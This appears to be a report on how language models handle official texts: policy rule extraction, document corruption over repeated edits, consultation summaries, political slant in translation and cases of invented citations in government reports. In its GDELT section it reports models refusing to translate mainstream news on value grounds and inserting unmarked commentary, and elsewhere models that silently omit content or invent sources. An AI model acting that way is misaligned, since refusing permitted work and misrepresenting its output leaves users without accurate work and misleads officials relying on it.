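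*PolicyKG* (2026) used small, openly available language models to turn institutions' policies into rules that a computer can process. The main model identified the type of rule correctly in 86.9 per cent of cases. It was weakest on permissions, classifying 22 out of 75 as duties, partly because "may" can express either permission or possibility. "A tenant may have a lodger" could mean that the council allows lodgers or that some tenants have one. Two other small models did about as well on a sample of 50 rules.

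Larger models seem to have little trouble telling obligations, permissions and prohibitions apart. In *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), models including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 turned legal provisions into formal logic and correctly labelled every item they extracted. An earlier system correctly labelled 47 out of 49.

Finding all the items was harder. Even the best set-up missed about 16 per cent of the legal terms on a list that people had drawn up, whereas the earlier system had missed only 9 per cent. If a model omitted a rule from an official text in this way, the rest would be accurate, but a reader wouldn't know that a rule was missing.

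Language models, at least somewhat older ones, also handle negation poorly. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) asked six models whether sentences expressed an obligation. In one set of sentences with no obligation word, GPT-4o answered yes for 6 per cent. After the researchers added an obligation word, it answered yes for 99 per cent, and when they negated that word, it still did so for 89 per cent. The figures for Llama-3.1-70B were 6, 93 and 70 per cent.

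Some of those answers may be defensible, because "must not" does impose a duty, although "does not have to" doesn't. The size of the effect suggests that the models responded mainly to the presence of an obligation word and much less to its meaning in the sentence. In the council's rule, a model could therefore misread "is not liable" as something else the tenant owes.

### What happens when a model edits a document again and again

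Staff usually put an official draft through a model more than once. They may ask for a new structure, then a shorter version, then changes after a consultation. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much of a document remains intact after a series of such tasks. The Microsoft researchers tested 19 language models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, music notation and computer code.

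Checking every edit by hand would have taken experts too long, so the researchers used round trips. They told the model to change a document and then, in a fresh session, to undo the change. In one test, the model had to split a non-profit organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them into one file in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original. Each test had ten round trips, or 20 edits, and each edit started from the result of the previous one, so errors could accumulate.

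For every field, the team wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares them with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40 per cent of the score, and the tips make up the rest. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score a lot. The study's headline figure, that the best models corrupt 25 per cent of a document's content, means that they lost an average of 25 points on these scores, not that a quarter of the words were wrong.

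| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large error by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

Across all 19 models, the average loss was about 50 points. Large errors, defined as drops of at least ten points in a single round trip, caused more than 80 per cent of the total loss. The models often returned a document almost intact and then damaged it badly in a single round trip. An official who finds the first few results perfect therefore has little assurance that the next one will be accurate.

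The weakest models mostly deleted content, which a reader may notice because the document gets shorter. With the two Claude models, deletion accounted for only about a quarter of the loss, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong.

People who edit official texts this way can reduce the problem, though not remove it, by keeping documents short and leaving unneeded files out of the prompt. In a smaller test on five fields, GPT 5.4 scored 91 after 20 edits of a document of about 1,000 tokens, but only 60 when the document was ten times as long. In the main test, leaving out related files that the task didn't need raised the same model's score from 71.5 to 77.8.

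The researchers also tested whether general-purpose scores could replace their 52 specialised scoring programs, comparing the two on 9,851 results. Where the original and the result were similar in length, even GPT 5.4's scores as a judge explained less than a quarter of the variation in the specialised scores. Language-model judges tended to give high marks to documents that looked right but contained serious errors, much as XCOMET did with the Swiss headnotes.

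#### How far this applies to policy texts

Few of the test documents resemble a housing policy, because the researchers looked for fields with their own file formats and avoided generic office documents. Every edit also had to be reversible, which ruled out simplifying a text, since nobody can recover the exact original from a simplified version. Few officials would split and merge the same document ten times without looking at it, so a single round trip is closer to ordinary use. The three strongest models lost 3 to 6 points after one.

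On the other hand, the models did worse on natural prose than on code and other highly structured files. We therefore can't infer a corruption rate for policy texts from the study, and it could be higher or lower than 25 per cent. The scores also compare each model with a perfect editor rather than a person, who would surely make mistakes too over ten rounds of splitting and merging.

After the paper attracted wide attention, the team published a clarification, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). It describes the test as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It gives the loss for strong models as roughly 19 to 34 per cent, but under 1 per cent for the programming language Python. It adds that commercial products can reduce such errors with verification steps and specialised tools. The point is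 reasonable, although Microsoft sells such products. In the paper's own experiment with tools, the four models tested did slightly worse than without them, but the set-up was basic.

Newer models may also do better. The score after 20 edits was 14.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and 71.5 for the March 2026 version of GPT 5.4. Developers have since released stronger models than any of the 19 in the study, and its results don't show how those models would perform.

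*WordEval* (November 2026), the newest related evidence, tests whether AI agents can make a requested edit in Word while preserving the rest of the document. Many of the eight systems struggled with single edits, and even the strongest did worse when it had to combine several. The results suggest that it remains difficult for these systems to edit a document without changing anything else. The scores are not error rates for office work, because the documents were artificial and the instructions were all in English.

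### Rewriting in plainer words

Plain-language rewriting is harder to test than translation because the output is supposed to differ from the source. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) offers the closest comparison with human work, though it studied essays. It took essays that people had revised after expert feedback, and had GPT-5-mini revise the same first drafts with the same feedback. The researchers then used software to turn each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far each revision's numbers were from the first draft's.

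The model's revisions changed the texts more than the human revisions did, even when the model was told to make minimal edits. They also moved the texts in much the same direction, towards a kind of text that none of the human writers had produced, while people's revisions were more varied. This fits the mechanism described above, in which each choice leans towards wording that is likely in general.

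A list of numbers reflects vocabulary and style as well as content, so a large shift doesn't prove that an essay's argument changed. The finding also doesn't settle whether the common direction has a political slant. And unlike a legal text, an essay has no defined terms or legal duties that a reviser must leave unchanged. The result still matters for officials because many of them would type "make minimal edits" to protect a legal text, and here that instruction did not keep the changes small.

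### Summarising what the public said

Public consultations are a good test of summarising, because an agency may receive thousands of comments and publish only a short account of them.

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, asked for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. *Where are the good policy ideas?*, by Imbue, an AI company that had submitted its own comment, analysed more than 1,450 of the replies. It found that 20 corporations, including Imbue, had used the exact phrase "risk-based" about regulation. Of the 20, only Imbue opposed the idea.

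Imbue describes risk-based regulation as relying on impact assessments and companies' internal precautions, at the expense of individual rights and liability for harm. A company can support it and still oppose stricter rules. If a summary shortened "supports risk-based regulation" to "supports regulation", a company that had asked for a light regime would appear to welcome regulation in general. Word-matching scores would barely change, because only one modifier is missing. An official who counted such summaries could report a consensus that didn't exist.

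Imbue's *The need for trust* describes using a language model to analyze the roughly 1,200 comments from individuals. The company first asked the model which concerns the comments described, but found that yes-or-no questions about each comment were more reliable. This makes sense because an open question lets the model decide what to mention, whereas a person can check the answer to "Does this comment call for regulation?"

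Imbue had colleagues answer the questions for a sample of comments, collected a larger set of answers from paid or volunteer members of the public, and checked where people's answers agreed with the model's. The comparison exposed faults in both the questions and the model. One question had combined loss of privacy with misuse of data, and the answers became more reliable once it covered only privacy. The model also had trouble with comments that used graphics or were not in English. This is a serious weakness in a public consultation because it could leave out people who already find it harder to be heard.

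Imbue concluded that a model that does well on one set of texts may not do well on another, and that an agency should test a model on its own material. According to NTIA, an employee read every one of the more than 1,440 comments, which is slower than using a model.

That is much harder with a larger consultation. Canada's 2025 consultation on its AI strategy drew more than 64,600 responses from over 11,300 participants, according to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*. The government used AI to help produce the summary it released in February 2026. According to Geist (2026), the work took weeks rather than the many months it would typically take.

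The government also used AI to analyse 32 papers and reports from its expert committee. It published all 32, so anyone could compare the summary with what the experts had written. Geist points out that it did not publish the public's survey responses. Readers of the February summary therefore could not check whether it had dropped a term such as "risk-based" from those responses.

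## Do models favour some political positions when they translate or restate policy?

If a model made mistakes at random, its summary of a public consultation would misreport supporters and opponents about equally. Mistakes that mainly affected one side would be worse, because they could change the overall result. Suppose a city council uses a language model to translate comments on a proposed rent cap. The quality might be uneven, with the model translating tenants' comments less well than landlords', perhaps because tenants write less formally. The wording might be slanted even if every translation is fluent, for example if the model turns "rent cap" into "price controls", a term that opponents prefer. Or the bias might be deliberate, if the developer trained the model to tone down criticism of landlords.

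Tests of a model's output can reveal uneven quality and slanted wording, but they rarely prove that developers intended it, because training text that no developer looked at can produce the same slant as a deliberate choice.

### Whose speeches come out better

The largest test of uneven quality uses speeches from the European Parliament. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) built a collection called 21-EuroParl from debates held between 2009 and 2011. Every sentence appears in 21 languages and is labelled with the speaker's political group. Five openly available models translated each of the 23,386 sentences from 2011 from every language into the other 20, a total of 420 language pairs. The models were Gemma 3, two sizes of Qwen3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and they ranged from 4 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model's network).

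Lerner and Yvon scored the output with BLEU and COMET, using the Parliament's own language versions as the reference. A score of 17 into Finnish and one of 41 into English aren't on the same scale, so Lerner and Yvon used a Borda count, a voting method, instead of averaging the scores. In each language pair, the group with the worst score gets no points, the next gets one, and so on up to the best.

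Here is a small version with four groups and three target languages. The scores are real BLEU averages for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, with points in brackets.

| Group | Into English | Into Spanish | Into Finnish | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists and Democrats | 41.59 (3) | 36.72 (2) | 16.88 (2) | 2.33 |
| European People's Party | 41.31 (2) | 37.48 (3) | 16.76 (1) | 2.00 |
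| Greens | 39.90 (1) | 35.02 (0) | 17.65 (3) | 1.33 |
| United Left | 39.76 (0) | 35.80 (1) | 16.00 (0) | 0.33 |

If the model translated all four groups equally well, each would average about 1.5. The method does not account for the size of the gap between groups. In translations into English, the Greens lead the United Left by 0.14 and the People's Party leads the Greens by 1.41, but each lead counts as one point.

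The full count covers eight groups, including members who belong to none, so the even score is 3.5 out of 7. These are the results for the same model:

| Group, roughly from left to right | Points from BLEU | Points from COMET |
|---|---|---|
| United Left | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Greens | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| Liberals | 4.73 | 5.16 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 4.65 | 5.81 |
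| Conservatives and Reformists | 3.33 | 4.32 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy (Eurosceptic right) | 3.33 | 3.44 |
| Non-attached members | 2.00 | 2.40 |

The other four models produced similar rankings. The three largest groups did best, and the United Left always came last or second to last. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the models favour the big parties of left and right over outsiders, not one end of the spectrum over the other. Most of the table fits this conclusion, but the Eurosceptic group scored close to even despite being about as small as the United Left, and the Greens were average on BLEU but near the bottom on COMET.

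#### What else could explain the gap

Political groups talk about different topics, and some topics are harder to translate. To check whether this explained the differences between groups, Lerner and Yvon used parliamentary committees as a stand-in for topic. Topic affected translation scores, but the speaker's group still had a separate, statistically significant effect. This held in 255 to 331 of the 420 language pairs when quality was measured with BLEU, depending on the model, and in at least 405 when it was measured with COMET. The speaker's original language also affected scores, but accounting for it did not remove the group effect.

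Neither check accounts for style. Members of a small protest party may use more sarcasm or more elaborate sentences, which would be harder to translate whatever their politics. All 420 language pairs use the same sentences, so a sentence that is hard to translate in one pair will probably be hard in most of them, which makes the agreement between pairs weaker evidence than it looks. Human translators may also have translated some speakers more freely, so the machine translations of those speakers would match the reference less closely. Lerner and Yvon want human judges to confirm the result on a smaller sample before anyone acts on it.

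The gap is also fairly small. The largest model scored 41.6 for the Socialists, a big party, and 39.8 for the United Left, a small one, when translating into English. The source language made a much bigger difference. The same model scored 48.7 from Spanish and 33.2 from Lithuanian.

In *Sur l'équité politique des grands modèles de langue multilingues* (2026), Lerner and Yvon looked for the cause of the bias by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text a high probability. A perplexity of 18 means roughly that the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely ones. Before it was trained to follow instructions, the large Llama model had a perplexity of about 18 for the two biggest groups and almost 22 for the non-attached members. This training barely changed the order of the groups. Lerner and Yvon infer that the bias comes from the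 general text used in the first stage of training.

The model may therefore replace a small party's unusual wording with more familiar wording, much as it replaces a legal term with a common word. But perplexity is only loosely related to translation quality. For example, the United Left's speeches had a lower perplexity than the Liberals', yet the model translated them much worse.

Perplexity needs no reference translation, so Lerner and Yvon could extend the comparison to national parliaments and party manifestos, covering 36 languages in all. In the ten languages where they could compare party families, social democratic manifestos averaged at least 3.0 points out of 4 in every model, and nationalist and far-right ones at most 0.8. They did not translate these texts, so it is only a prediction that translation quality would also differ among them.

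#### What small models can say about current ones

Lerner and Yvon lacked the resources to run the largest open models, and the ones they tested are far weaker than today's best. Llama's translation quality improved between 8 and 70 billion parameters, but the ranking of the groups hardly changed (correlation 0.98). So a larger model will not necessarily treat parties more equally, though it may make the inequality less important. If a current model makes very few errors for anyone, a party could come last in every language pair and still be translated almost as well as the others. A Borda count would not show this improvement, because it uses only rankings.

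The finding matters when an institution translates many people's views and then weighs them against one another. The EU did this in its Conference on the Future of Europe, a public consultation that used automatic translation. Lerner and Yvon urge "extreme caution" with such uses. The finding hardly matters for an official text such as a tax notice, because it has a single author.

### When a translation changes sides

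A translation can score well and still turn support into opposition. In *Biases in Translation*, Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026) tested whether models preserve a text's stance, meaning its position on an issue. They adapted McNemar's test, a statistical method for before-and-after comparisons that uses only the cases that changed.

Suppose the council receives 100 comments supporting its rent cap and 100 opposing it. If translation flips 11 comments in each direction, the council still counts 100 on each side, although it has misreported the views of 22 people. If translation instead turns 20 supporters into opponents and only 2 opponents into supporters, the council counts 82 for and 118 against. McNemar's test squares the difference between the number of flips in each direction and divides by the total number of flips, which here gives (20 − 2)² ÷ 22, or about 14.7. Chance would produce a value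 above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so this translation leans systematically against the cap.

Shafiabadi and Yvon applied their tests to twelve multilingual models, and none reliably preserved stance in every language direction they tried. This is a demanding standard, since a model fails if it is unreliable in a single direction, so a council can't use the result to estimate how many of its comments would have their stance reversed. The result does show that choosing a well-known model isn't enough to ensure that stance is preserved.

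A model's political bias can depend on the direction of translation. *We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) cites work by Levit and colleagues, who found a leftward bias from Hebrew into English and a rightward one from English into Hebrew, though not in every model. The paper also cites Smirnov, who found that translations of a controversial civil-society document made it look legitimate or illegitimate depending on whether the source was Russian or Ukrainian.

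#### Refusals and added comments

The GDELT Project, which collects and analyses news from around the world, ran into more obvious changes when it tried language models on news articles. GDELT Project's *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values*" describes three:

- Some models refused to translate mainstream news stories, on the ground that the story went against their developer's values.
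- Some changed the tone. "Bidenomics" became "President Biden's economic policies", which could make an attack on Biden sound neutral. In more extreme cases, models rewrote Kremlin statements so that they praised the Ukrainian government.
- Some added comments of their own. After a Russian official's claim about removing Nazis from Ukraine, a model might insert a sentence calling the claim false, without marking it as a translator's note.

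The inserted comment may be true, but it is a serious mistranslation. A foreign ministry that relied on the output could conclude that Moscow had publicly contradicted itself. A refusal does less harm because the user knows something is missing.

GDELT gives examples but no counts, and the references to Biden suggest that the models were from 2024 or earlier. It also contrasts the models with older software, which it describes as designed to be neutral, but this is too generous to the older software. Older systems did not add lectures, but they still had to choose words, as the Virginia health department found.

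### A recipe for "the enemy"

Gorovaia and her colleagues tested what models do when the user leaves a political choice open. In a study reported in September 2026, they asked eight models to translate an English recipe into the language of an "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming the language. The recipe was for either a national dish or ordinary pancakes. They made the requests in 17 languages and collected 15,680 responses.

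The safest response would be to ask which language the user wants. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this most often, but the models generally picked a language. Every model answered at least some Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani requests with a recipe in Russian, and some Hebrew requests with a recipe in Arabic. Russian was the most common choice after English for nearly every model and every term. It was even more common for pancakes, where the models had no national dish to suggest a language. No model defaulted to the language of its developer's country.

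Mistral Large, a French model, chose Russian for some Spanish and Portuguese requests that mentioned an "aggressor", but almost never switched languages when that word was replaced with "coloniser". The models also differed in whether they gave reasons for their choice. Among the Chinese models, the detailed results show only Qwen 3.7 Plus choosing without explanation, although the paper's summary describes the Chinese models as a group this way. DeepSeek, GLM-5 and Kimi were among the models that gave reasons most often, and those reasons were usually about a conflict.

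A model's choice of Russian for a Ukrainian speaker's "enemy" is weak evidence of political bias, because it is a reasonable guess at what the user means. The researchers warn against treating it as an endorsement. They also used another language model, GPT-4o, to classify the responses, and they report patterns without testing them statistically. No official would send such a request, but one might well ask for a notice "in the local language" of a region where two communities dispute what that language is. If the model picks a language without checking which one the official means, it makes a political decision on the agency's behalf.

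### The Senkaku Islands in Chinese

When each side in a dispute has its own name for a place, a translator has no neutral option. For example, Japan administers a group of small islands it calls the Senkakus, which China claims and calls the Diaoyu Islands.

On 10 February 2025, Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, reported in English on China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States. Software translated the subtitles on its live online stream from English into several languages. A staff member noticed that the Chinese subtitles used China's name for the Senkaku Islands, in the phrases "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands", according to *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025), an article from the Yomiuri newspaper's English edition reproduced in the AI Incident Database. NHK shut down the subtitle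 service in every language the same day and announced the decision two days later. Its president, Nobuo Inaba, said that unstable translation had made it "not an appropriate service for NHK" and that the broadcaster urgently needed its own system.

The Yomiuri counted nine languages, while the news agency Jiji counted ten in AI Incident Database's *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025). The difference is probably whether they counted simplified and traditional Chinese separately, judging by the list in ABU's *NHK WORLD-JAPAN introduces Ukrainian subtitles* (2022). Both reported that NHK used Google's translation software. Viewers saw a notice that the translation was automatic and might be incomplete, according to another Japanese report in the AI Incident Database, but NHK evidently didn't think the notice was enough.

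Chinese readers would have known which islands the report meant by "Diaoyu", and a system trained on Chinese text would naturally choose that name because most Chinese text uses it. The translation kept the facts but changed the speaker's apparent position, because Japan's public broadcaster appeared to use the name preferred by the country that disputes Japan's claim. The wording was slanted, but nobody has shown that this was intentional. The subtitles were journalism, not an official text, but translation could slant a foreign ministry's statement in the same way.

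NHK had a particular reason to be nervous, because the previous August a Chinese man working for the broadcaster had departed from his script on a Chinese-language radio programme and said that the islands belonged to China. A Tokyo court later ordered him to pay ¥11 million, The Japan Times reports. He favoured China's position deliberately and far more explicitly than the software, which seems to have done so by default.

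According to Gorovaia and her colleagues, a 2024 study by Li and colleagues found that language models tended to favour the territorial claims of the country whose language the user wrote in. The study also found that telling a model to adopt a persona could easily shift its answer. A government that uses a language model to produce a map or travel advice in several languages could therefore end up endorsing different borders in different versions.

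Political output can also result from a malfunction. In spring 2025, users found that Google Translate turned some harmless inputs into alarming Chinese sentences, including one about Chinese people facing death. According to the press reports collected in OECD's *Google Translate Malfunctions Yield Inflammatory Translations*, the fault has since been fixed.

### Models that follow Beijing's line

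In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. On a set of politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the newest DeepSeek model tested, V3.1, did so in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

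CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, with a longer list of questions. Each question was paired with a list of party talking points, and the score is the average share of those points that the model's answer agrees with. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, Kimi scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. These scores can't be compared directly with the earlier figures because the questions changed.

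CAISI has a stake in the results because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the DeepSeek results to announce that "American AI dominates". Just Security, a law and policy website, went beyond CAISI's published figures when it wrote in 2026 that CAISI had found this alignment deepening with every new Chinese model. In the Kimi results, the new model was about as censored in Chinese as a DeepSeek model released half a year earlier.

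Tests from outside the US government have had similar results, though. CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, summarises a study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* that put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60 per cent of the time, and the Western ones 0 to 3 per cent. When the Chinese models did answer, they were more likely to dispute the question, leave out important information or invent facts. Omissions are the most worrying of these for an official who wants a summary, because nothing in the answer reveals them.

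Researchers disagree about whether switching to English helps. CAISI found much less alignment in English. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims that pro-Beijing sources spread in 2025. The models repeated the claims 40 per cent of the time in English and behaved almost identically in Mandarin. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which tested three Chinese chatbots on about 30 topics, also found nearly the same answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. The choice of questions probably explains part of the disagreement, since NewsGuard used only claims that Beijing's supporters were promoting. An agency therefore can't rely on an English prompt to avoid the problem.

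The case for deliberate design is strongest here. The US House Select Committee on the CCP says that DeepSeek covertly adjusts its answers to match party propaganda "as required by Chinese law". The committee is openly hostile to DeepSeek, but China's own guidance for government departments also calls for models to refuse some questions. The high refusal rates are also consistent with deliberate design, because training on state newspapers might lead a model to repeat the party's opinions but is unlikely to make it refuse questions.

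Such training can be reversed. Although several governments bar DeepSeek from official devices, an agency may still use a model that another company has built from it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model and another derived from it. The DeepSeek model wrote that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the derived model wrote that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Knowing where a model originated is therefore a poor substitute for testing the version the agency will run.

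All these tests measure a model's own answers, so they don't show how well a Chinese model translates or restates a text that the user supplies, which is what most officials would use it for. A model that won't discuss Tiananmen Square may still translate a housing rule well.

### Slant in Western models

The American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, according to Osmonbekov's (2026) report in *Fortune* on a study in *Nature*. The study found evidence that text from China's state-controlled media gets into AI training data and can influence what models say about the country. The developers probably did not want this. They collected Chinese newspapers along with other training text, and censors had already decided what those newspapers could print.

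A smaller experiment suggests that language has a similar effect on how models rate politicians. Dartmouth's *Student Research Examines Loyalties of Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers asked DeepSeek and GPT-4o to rate world leaders on a five-point scale. GPT-4o rated Xi Jinping much lower than DeepSeek did. DeepSeek's ratings also varied with the language. It gave Xi his highest ratings in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and gave Western leaders higher ratings in English.

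Most studies find that language models lean left on domestic politics. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave several open models the 38 statements in the Wahl-O-Mat, a tool that German voters use to compare their views with the parties'. The models could answer yes, neutral or no. The researchers compared these answers with each party's, giving one point for a match, half a point for answers one step apart and nothing for opposite answers, then averaged the points.

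The researchers used these averages to calculate how far each model sat from the centre of the Bundestag, on a scale where 100 per cent is the far left. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9 per cent, those with 32 billion 14 per cent, and the largest 22 per cent. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model in the group, had a middling left lean, so its origin made no visible difference to its positions on German policy. The scale may understate the models' lean, because it places the Greens at the exact centre.

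Lerner and Yvon point out a well-known weakness of opinion tests, which is that reversing the order of "agree or disagree" in a question can change a model's answer. Their own results are another reason not to read too much into such tests, because models of the kind that lean left in questionnaires translated the Parliament's most left-wing group worst.

Researchers also disagree about where the slant comes from. Lerner and Yvon trace unequal translation to the first stage of training. Bladon and Bent, whose 2026 study Gorovaia and her colleagues cite, trace much of the geopolitical bias to the later stage, in which people shape how the model responds. Both could be right, since the first study measured how well a model translates other people's words and the second measured which positions its own answers favour. The difference matters to an agency because a developer may be able to retrain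 a model whose answers include unrequested opinions, but better instructions are unlikely to help much if the model was trained on too little text from small parties or in Lithuanian.

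## What has gone wrong when public bodies issued machine-made text?

Tests can measure how often a model makes mistakes, but not whether an agency will catch them before it issues the text. The evidence on that comes from a small number of cases in which somebody noticed a mistake only afterwards. Most involve references to studies that don't exist. Cases in which a model changed the meaning of something true are harder to find, and the best-documented one comes from a children's court in Australia.

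### The doll in the court report

In 2023, a child protection worker in the state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. The report concerned a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences, though not against the child. The court relies on such reports, which are not public notices, to decide whether a child needs protection.

According to the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), one passage of the worker's report said the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later passage counted the same doll in the parents' favour, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" they had provided to support the child's development. The same paragraph reduced violent and sexual behaviour to "alleged misconduct".

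The line about toys was wrong because of a fact elsewhere in the same document. It wasn't fabricated, since the child did have the doll and dolls are normally suitable for children.

According to the regulator, the worker gave ChatGPT details of the case and it failed to take the context into account. Nobody could confirm this, because the department's logs recorded which staff had visited ChatGPT but not what they had typed. The worker said they used the tool to save time and to turn bullet points into full paragraphs, and that they removed names first. The regulator didn't believe the claim about names, partly because colleagues had reportedly seen the worker enter clients' names while demonstrating the tool. If the worker submitted the notes a few lines at a time, the model may never have received the fact about the father and the doll, and even a much better model could have made the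 same mistake.

The worker claimed to have checked the output, and a team manager reviewed and signed off the report. A lawyer from the department noticed the problem about a week later, on the day of another hearing. The unusual language and poor risk assessment made the lawyer suspicious. The report had American spellings and some sentences that made no sense. Current models write more smoothly, so lawyers may have to spot the contradiction without those clues in future cases.

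The department withdrew the report and gave the court a new one. The regulator found that the errors had not changed any decision by the department or the court, which had removed the child from the parents' care before the worker wrote the report. The recorded harm was to privacy. The child's mother, father and carer described feeling anxious or overwhelmed when they learned that their information had gone to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The regulator ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until November 2026.

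### New York's flood warnings

In 2024, New York City sent drones over flood-prone neighbourhoods in four boroughs to broadcast a storm warning in English and Spanish. Video of the Spanish version spread on social media, where one user called it "almost incomprehensible" and another compared it to a literal Google translation. ABC News' *Drones warned New York City residents about storm flooding* reports that the emergency management commissioner, Zach Iscol, apologised and posted the full Spanish text. He said the recording was faulty but the translation was sound.

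Software was probably to blame for the pronunciation rather than the wording, although the agency had described the message as "computer generated", which could cover both. The case is therefore weak evidence about machine translation, but people often cite such incidents without distinguishing a bad accent from a bad translation.

The difference hardly matters to someone standing in the street. About a quarter of New Yorkers speak Spanish at home. In 2021, eleven people drowned in basement apartments in the city when the remnants of a hurricane passed through. Nobody has documented an injury from the drone message. The agency said it had developed and approved the message under its standard protocols, and declined to say what it would change. Those protocols evidently didn't ensure that a Spanish speaker listened to the finished recording and could stop its release.

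Language Log's *Washington State Spanish* (2026) quotes an Associated Press report that callers to Washington State's licensing department who asked for automated service in Spanish heard an AI voice speaking English with a strong Spanish accent. Someone seems to have switched the voice to Spanish but left the script in English. The fault lasted for months, although anyone who called the number and pressed 2 would have noticed it within seconds.

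### Studies that don't exist

In 2026, Rest of World, a publication that covers technology outside the West, collected five cases in which AI-generated text or references appeared in official or semi-official documents. A sixth case, involving the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), comes from an American court ruling quoted in Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026).

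| Document | Faults | Who pointed them out |
|---|---|---|
| US "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, May 2025 | Non-existent studies, wrong authors and journals, wrong conclusions drawn from real studies | Journalists |
| Deloitte's review of a welfare compliance system for the Australian government, July 2025 | Up to 20 invented references, and allegedly invented quotations | An academic, who alerted the press |
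| Deloitte's health report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador | Invented studies | The Independent, a news outlet |
| Two threat reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 2025 | 26 of 492 footnotes wrong in one of them | Researchers at a German public university |
| South Africa's draft national AI policy, April 2026 | At least 6 of 67 sources invented | The news site News24 |
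| HHS notices inviting bids for teen pregnancy grants, June 2026 | Of seven articles, two apparently invented and three missing from the journals named | A federal judge |

A language model can invent a reference the same way it writes anything else, by filling in the names, year, title and journal with something likely. The likeliest names for a topic belong to people who work on it. This would explain why the Canadian report described in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) attached real researchers' names to fake studies.

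A familiar name makes an invented study more convincing and can harm the person named. An article in The African Mirror argues that the South African draft created a false appearance of African scholarly authority and cast highly respected authors in a false light. A scholar could find their name on a claim they never made and may disagree with, in a document that carries the government's authority.

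#### Did a model really do it?

The evidence that a model was responsible varies widely. It is strongest for Australia, where Deloitte told the finance department in a September 2025 email that generative AI tools had caused errors in the footnotes and reference list, according to Rest of World. But BABL AI's *Deloitte to Refund Part of $290,000 Government Contract After AI Errors* reports that the firm declined to tell the Associated Press whether AI had produced the mistakes. ENISA also admitted that its reports contained AI-generated sources.

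The Washington Post found the string "oaicite" attached to some web links in the American children's health report. Many people regard that string as a sign that the text came from ChatGPT. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the errors "formatting issues", and a corrected version appeared within hours. Formatting issues could explain a garbled link or a misplaced journal name, but not a citation to a study that doesn't exist.

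In South Africa, the minister responsible called AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation". American judge Christopher Cooper made a similar inference from the references, which he said had "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

People also cite articles they haven't read, misremember journals and draw conclusions that a study doesn't support, so a reference to the wrong journal is poor evidence of AI use. Techdirt notes that a 2025 HHS report to Congress on COVID-19 vaccines relied on unpublished studies and misdescribed others. An official could easily have made those errors without AI. A citation to an article that doesn't exist is much harder to explain as carelessness.

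#### A secure tool with the same fault

Deloitte reviewed Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises welfare recipients who don't meet obligations such as attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) asked the firm to compare the system's computer code with the law and the department's policy. According to a record released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte and DEWR discussed using generative AI to make the work more efficient.

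The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Accounting Times reports that DEWR itself licensed the tool and hosted it in the department's cloud account. This arrangement can keep confidential material away from a public chatbot, but it doesn't stop the model from inventing a source. Deloitte disclosed its use of the tool only in the corrected version.

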